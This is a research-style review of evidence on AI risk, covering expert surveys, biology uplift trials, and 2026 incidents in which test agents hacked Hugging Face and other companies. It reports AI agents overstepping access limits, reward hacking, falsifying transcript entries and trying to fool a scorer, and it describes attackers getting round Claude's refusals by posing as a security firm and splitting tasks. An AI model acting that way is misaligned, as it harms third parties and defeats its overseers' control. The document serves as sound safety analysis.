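The argument is weaker for biology than for software. A company can send out a software fix overnight, but a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, so a delay of a few months helps more in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker also faces slow physical steps, which governments can make harder now. But by their own account, governments have done little of this. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many other organisations to cooperate, while a president can restrict AI companies acting alone.

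Some resilience measures, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be, but others, such as publishing powerful models openly, would help only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about it. They admit that open publication could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would do it cautiously and stay ready to change course, although nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

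### How their claims about pace have fared

AI has reached people faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Shimabukuro (2026) reports a finding from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that generative AI reached 53% of adults within three years of ChatGPT's launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that hours of use matter more than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The 53% figure also counts users, so it doesn't show that they were wrong about hours of use. Thompson's evidence supports them, since he found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

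Change has been fastest in AI research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check it.

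AI could speed up researchers without being able to replace them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the website Interconnects, predicts that AI will become central to AI research, but that adding more agents and computing power will also bring more waste and repetition, making progress closer to linear than explosive.

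Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that their conclusions would hold however fast researchers invented new methods. Narayanan has since added an exception. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He writes in an online note that people can stay in control as long as AI research has to pass through them at enough points, but that those points could disappear if AI systems did all the work of building their successors. He considers this a better target for regulation than limits on computing power.

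This is close to what MIRI fears, although Narayanan says he isn't very worried about it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that gradual early effects do not make AI a normal technology. Narayanan partly concedes this by making his exception, since slow adoption so far is weak evidence about what would happen once AI systems could improve themselves without people.

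### Four surveys of opinion

Few researchers have set out their views as fully as MIRI or Narayanan and Kapoor, but surveys give some idea of how common each worry is. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed specialists in AI safety and governance. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who write AI papers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

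| Survey | Date of answers | Who answered | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | 2021 | 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers | If AI has caused an existential catastrophe, which scenario was it? |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 experts on AI | How severe will the harm from each of 24 risks be by 2030? |
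| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | How likely is a catastrophe if AI progress is slow, or rapid? |

The specialists surveyed in 2021 gave an average of about 50% to scenarios in which AI systems take control of the future. They split this fairly evenly among a single system that suddenly becomes superintelligent, many systems that acquire arbitrary goals in training, and a slower decline in which systems pursue crude targets such as lower reported crime. They gave 26% to war and misuse together, and 25% to other causes. Individuals disagreed sharply, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

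Clarke and colleagues did not offer competition as a separate answer. But in the slow decline, competitive pressure probably leads people to deploy the systems despite warnings, so some of the 50% may reflect a fear of racing.

When O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the replies of AI researchers in general by subject, malicious use came first with 10.6%, ahead of misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4% named existential risk, while 4.0% fell into a separate category for alignment and control. International competition and conflict received 0.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to regard AI as normal technology. That is a lot to infer from a question about a single worry, since someone might name the harm they expect soonest and still think extinction possible. The answers are also nearly two years older than the paper, and the response rate was only 7.6%.

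The experts in the Delphi study expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, and competitive dynamics 16.6%. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures, so these estimates do not show that the experts ranked loss of control above racing. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to democracy or privacy, all far short of extinction.

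The experts also considered what would happen if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. They still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks and for power centralisation, but no longer for competitive dynamics. This suggests the experts think ordinary measures could reduce the danger from racing. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, warns against leaving those measures to the companies, which lose ground to competitors if they slow down.

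The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The question doesn't separate misuse from loss of control. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI-related disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They mentioned people deliberately weaponising AI less often, about as often as transport accidents.

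Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question did not distinguish between causes, so a researcher who feared engineered plagues could give the same number as one who feared an AI takeover. O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally that asking researchers for predictions hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

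### Why the results seem to conflict

The same person could answer these surveys very differently, depending on the question, without changing her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody uses AI to kill ten million people, and a 1% chance that a misaligned system kills all eight billion of us. She would name misuse if asked which is more likely, and misalignment if asked which could kill more people.

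| Question | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to kill more than a million people? | 10% | 1% |
| How many deaths should we expect on average? | 1 million | 80 million |
| What share of the risk of extinction does it account for? | None | All |

If O’Donovan and colleagues asked for her greatest worry, she might name either.

Experts' answers also depend on the time horizon. The Delphi study stops at 2030, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 would leave out its dangers but still count a terrorist attack in 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate under rapid progress rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100.

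The surveys also reached different people. Many researchers probably went into AI safety because they already feared a takeover, which would push up the 2021 figures. Authors of AI papers include scientists who use AI only as a tool in other fields. Among the paper authors surveyed, about 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

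None of these surveys can establish where the danger lies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI catastrophes have no precise model and no history comparable to the records insurers use to estimate the chance of a car crash. The estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude, and averaging them doesn't supply the missing evidence. Surveys are more useful for finding out which facts people's fears depend on. The median expert's estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. Fear of a takeover also depends on whether developers can control the systems they build, which researchers can at least partly test on existing models.

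## Evidence on whether developers can control advanced systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out. The case is unusually well documented. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August and that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis the same day.

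### What the agents did

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. They ran in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

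The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and one discovered that it could leave notes for others on an internal service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some handed out assignments, and others recruited volunteers for risky experiments.

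Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended weakness. But they had also found the published paper about the test, and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, which seemed a promising place to look. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

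The agents also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. The effort did not help the agents, because they could have passed with the answers they already had. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had obtained the flag.

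METR found that the agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in anyway. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because its instructions didn't cover real companies, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

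A few agents refused to take part. Some kept to narrower limits while breaking larger ones. For example, one asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and another vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

### What OpenAI had switched off, and what it missed

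OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, for the good reason that it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its public models and without the automatic reviewer that checks their actions. OpenAI had a system for monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not use it on these tests, even though monitoring would not have made the measurements less accurate.

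People also missed several warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, and they decided the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, but the leaders handling the outage didn't realise what the agents had been using the service for. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

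OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' conduct to their habits of *reward hacking* (getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend), continuing when a task looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

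METR's investigators reached similar findings about what the agents did but could not say how the behaviour arose. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they studied and could remove confidential material from their report. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

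### Similar cases elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the test computers were already connected to the internet and the models had not broken out of anything. Claude's instructions said that the computers were not connected. Claude was looking for a hidden flag and mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

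The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it carried on. It obtained access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Part of its evidence was that the computers' calendars showed the year 2026.
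- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considered these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. But Anthropic's search had missed some records, and in September it disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then searched 481 million records and found no others. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that by then Anthropic was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of Mythos 5, which is a concern about the model as well as the test.

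In a similar case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into a company during a test and changed some of that company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Irregular had also worked on this test. It blamed the same fault in the set-up and denied that there had been a "sandbox escape", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

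Google's Gemini broke into three companies, one of them by guessing passwords. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Google as saying that the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. He also notes that Google knew about the cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from a company's silence about such incidents.

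The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, it counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet (AISI technical report, quoted in Willison, 2026). None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. Most came from an agent running on Mythos 5. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe. Internet access explains how the agents could reach real people, but not why they would try to deceive anyone.

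### What laboratory studies had found

Before these incidents, most of the evidence about loss of control came from experiments. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 such studies, which covered eight properties that could contribute to a system seeking power and escaping its developers' control. They asked three questions about each study:

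- *Construct validity*: does it measure the property it claims to measure? A model that appears to deceive people may only be repeating a pattern from its training text.
- *Content validity*: does it cover the whole property, or only a small part?
- *External validity*: would the result hold outside the experiment?

Three authors rated each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. If a study was clearly insufficient on any of the three questions, they classed its evidence as "speculative". If it mostly warranted caution, they classed the evidence as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. Only a study with mostly sound ratings could make a property "highly" plausible or implausible. They then combined the studies of each property.

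| Property | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to achieve a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing the task as intended | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning the wrong goal in training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
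| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or alteration | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself without human help | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Understanding what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

The overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible". This grade measures the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger, so a large risk could get a low grade if the experiments on it were weak. Uuk and colleagues found few negative results. They gave the low grade mainly because the positive results came from artificial settings and no study scored highly on external validity. The studies they chose also probably included too many striking results, since those attract the most attention.

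The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the models involved in the 2026 incidents. Those incidents provide some of the real-world evidence that the experiments lacked, at least for reward hacking, because the agents damaged real companies while pursuing a score. However, they were not controlled experiments, and they provide much less evidence about replication or self-preservation.

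Uuk and colleagues list situational awareness among the properties that would make a system harder to control, and the best study they found suggests that models lack it. Mythos 5 fits that finding, since it took the correct date as proof that it was in a simulation. But its poor understanding made it more dangerous in this case, because it attacked real systems that it thought were fake.

Researchers may never get stronger laboratory evidence about the most serious dangers. For example, the most realistic way to test whether a system can copy itself across the internet and evade removal would be to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do.

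The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems show early signs of some abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that could enable it. According to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, the report also calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report's judgement about ability still looks right, since OpenAI regained control of its agents once it noticed them, but the report came out in February, before anyone had disclosed the incidents.

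The following month, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe arising from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR was more confident of this because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody yet knew that an early version had broken into a company's systems during a test in January. That one break-in hardly makes a catastrophe likely, but it makes the absence of known incidents less reassuring.

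### Whether monitoring would catch it

OpenAI's most hopeful finding is that monitors it had not used during the incident were very effective at flagging the relevant activity when it later ran them on the records. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

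This kind of monitoring works only while models write down what they are up to, and the agents in July did so freely. METR found that they put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain faked entries, though all the fakes METR found were small trials. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer reading the full record would have seen that too, and they seem to have assumed that nobody would look.

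Future models may be less open about hacking. METR thinks the agents' lack of concern may come from their training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training models on what they write in their reasoning. If a developer penalised its models for writing about hacking, they might only learn to stop mentioning it, and the developer would then lose its best warning that they were hacking.

Oversight also depends on someone reading what the models write. METR had only six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long or nearly so. It gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials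 to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the assistant's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to check the first, suggested that the account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved it.

METR saw no sign that the assistants were lying but could not rule that out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to use AI systems to look for deceit in other AI systems. METR's experience supports using AI for its speed, since people could not have read so much in the time, but is less encouraging about its reliability.

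### Early failure or faulty test

Some people see the incidents as early, mild forms of the failure MIRI predicts. No person directed the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents gathered passwords, computing power and access without always knowing what they would use them for. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. This behavior is close to what the theory of power-seeking predicts, since access and resources help with almost any goal. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

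Others blame the tests. Experts quoted in IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* think the models were aggressively pursuing the goals people had given them, under unusual conditions, and had not spontaneously decided to attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, developers told models to hack, removed the filters that would have stopped them, and gave some of them impossible tasks. The remedies would be ordinary, such as better isolation, working monitors and solvable tasks.

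The second reading fits the Anthropic and Meta cases fairly well. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors gave those companies' models access to the internet, whereas an OpenAI agent got there on its own through a previously unknown flaw. Claude had also been told that everything it could reach was simulated. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse because it continued after recognising that a company was real.

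In OpenAI's case, faulty test design explains why the agents were stuck and why nobody stopped them, but not why so many broke rules they had correctly understood. The instructions allowed only one way of getting the flag, and a person given an impossible exam question would not normally break into the offices of the examiner's business partners.

OpenAI's best evidence for an engineering solution comes from a test it built afterwards. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. That is a large improvement, but the number of remaining failures depends on how often people run the model. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 100 goes wrong without these measures and one in 10,000 with them. A million runs with them would still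 produce about 100 failures, and the agents in July showed that one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others. The safeguards also have to be switched on, and OpenAI left them off while testing one of its most capable models, even though it already had most of them.

The first reading has weaknesses too. The agents were trying to get a better score, not power over people, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans. They often tried to evade automatic security checks, but usually to get past the next obstacle. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help the others. This is the opposite of the self-preservation that the theory predicts for a single system, although a group with a shared goal can lose some members and still achieve it. When OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July,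 it began shutting the runs down, and the agents did not lock anybody out, unlike the agent in the invented blackout. The incident therefore doesn't count as loss of control under the 2026 report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that probing beyond permitted limits and the worst kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of this cheating. The pattern fits Byrnes's prediction that models would become more ruthless as developers relied more on rewarding results. Anthropic's cases point the other way, since its newest model was the only one that stopped. But Anthropic warns against concluding much from three models in three different situations.

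Further evidence could distinguish the engineering view, that faulty tests caused the violations, from the more worrying view that the problem lies in what the agents have learned. Developers could leave the filters off but give agents solvable tasks, clear limits and an approved way to give up. If faulty tests were the cause, agents should then almost never leave their permitted area. If they still leave it when doing so would improve their scores, the problem lies in what they have learned. OpenAI has begun training its models to stop safely and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, so the behaviour of more capable successors will also be evidence. A steady fall in violations in both their actions and their written reasoning would favour the engineering view. If violations became rarer in the reasoning but continued in the actions, that would be strong evidence for the more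 worrying view.

Tests of whether developers can control a model have to resemble real work closely, or the model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Outsiders also need access to training records, which METR did not have for its study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for independent inquiries into the causes of such incidents.

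Even if ordinary engineering can stop agents from attacking companies on their own, the agents will still be able to carry out such attacks. OpenAI warns that, as similar abilities spread, other people may deliberately use these abilities.

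## Evidence on what malicious actors can do with AI

People had been using AI agents to break into organisations for almost a year before OpenAI gave that warning. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

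### Spies and thieves with AI agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. After a person chose a target, the AI mapped its network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. The AI also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The attackers developed few tools of their own, relying mostly on free security programs and a system for coordinating them.

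Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The group got round this by pretending to be a security firm testing a client's defences and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor described this difficulty when they argued that a model often can't tell what it is helping with. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the spies had to check its results.

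A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described many more cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the cyber cases illustrate the range.

| Who acted | What AI added | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Spies whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage | Rebuilt their malware automatically whenever security products detected it | Emails from at least two makers of drone components, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
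| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Did nearly all the work in one theft | Data from about 200 customers of a single software supplier |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Student data from an education company, and citizens' addresses from a government agency |
| One French-speaking political activist | Helped develop a new way into websites and managed a team of agents | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

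Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The activist's case supports this fairly well, since one person ran a campaign that would recently have needed a skilled team. The undergraduates are a weaker example because they were studying computer engineering, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

The misuse extended beyond hacking. A Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with Claude personas that posed as real people. In two weeks, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the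 group fielded a working weapon.

These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, not typical ones, but misuse in general is common. The company banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone between March 2025 and March 2026.

It is harder to say how much of the damage would have happened without AI. ShinyHunters is known for several large data thefts, and criminals were stealing passwords and extorting companies long before they had AI agents. AI seems mainly to have increased the amount of these familiar crimes by letting criminals work faster and attack more victims at once. In one breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft in a few hours.

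### How much AI contributed to the Binance theft

AI's role is most disputed in the most expensive case on record. On about 29 October 2026, hackers took roughly $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI and the Secret Service attribute the theft to a North Korean hacking group.

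*Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Binance's own account of the attack. In that account, it began in June, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers knew who worked on its wallet software. In September they posed as recruiters, offered another engineer a job interview and set an assignment that contained malicious code. In October they used that engineer's computer to access one of Binance's internal AI tools, which helped them reach the computers of two more engineers.

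Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, responded that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the hackers relied on a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an engineer's overly broad permissions. "None of it required a model," he says. He thinks the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool the hackers could turn against it.

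Both men have something to gain from their explanations. Losing to a powerful new technology is less embarrassing for Binance than losing to a fake job interview, and Segal's company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. But Segal's version fits the published sequence of events much better. The hackers did move the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions, but an ordinary program can do that. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" thefts like this soon, but that is a prediction about future thefts. The Binance theft is good evidence that a determined state can steal billions, but not that it needs AI to do so.

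The damage was also partly reversible, unlike deaths in a pandemic. Other cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion, about 43% of the total. The Justice Department obtained authority to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of that (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). By mid-November Binance said it had replaced everything the hackers took (Law360, *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*).

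### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

In biology, most of the evidence comes from trials rather than attacks. Researchers measure *uplift*, the ability AI gives people beyond what they could do with only the internet and other ordinary resources.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, without being taught how to do them or told which materials to use. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

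In the trial, four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The intermediate steps are more informative because more people reached them. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped somewhat, but the trial didn't establish that it did.

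Participants' experience suggests why AI didn't help more. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but in work that depended on exact genetic sequences they often made mistakes that novices were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

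Trials on computers give a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The AI developer Reflection ran a small trial before releasing its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither Beam nor the comparison model, Kimi K3, gives novices material help with planning a biological weapon. But the result was not statistically significant, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

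The table sets these beside two smaller laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory work | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people to be sure |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
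| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Questions and coding on a computer | Accuracy over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of novices | Writing a plan | No material help from either model |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such results directly, because answering questions, planning experiments and carrying them out are different skills. It still makes sense that AI helps novices most with desk work and much less with work that needs practised manual skills.

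The reassuring result is also becoming outdated, because the models in the largest trial are now about 18 months old. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, notes that trials with people are expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Researchers will therefore usually measure the uplift from models that developers have already replaced.

### What developers say about their newest models

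Test scores are much quicker to obtain. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on a virology test where experts score about 22%. It also warns that a model may deliberately underperform if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial, so a low result does not prove low ability.

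Hong and colleagues' trial shows that high scores may mean little in the laboratory. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which raises the concern that AI could spread dangerous skills and notes that researchers had hardly studied whether high scores lead to better laboratory work.

Developers have mostly dealt with this uncertainty by assuming the worse case. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer say this of its current models, and has restricted them more tightly as a precaution. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists another 2026 model that kept a "High" risk rating although its biological uplift was only "modest". Developers therefore often give a high rating because they can't rule out that a model would provide serious help, rather than because they have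 seen it do so.

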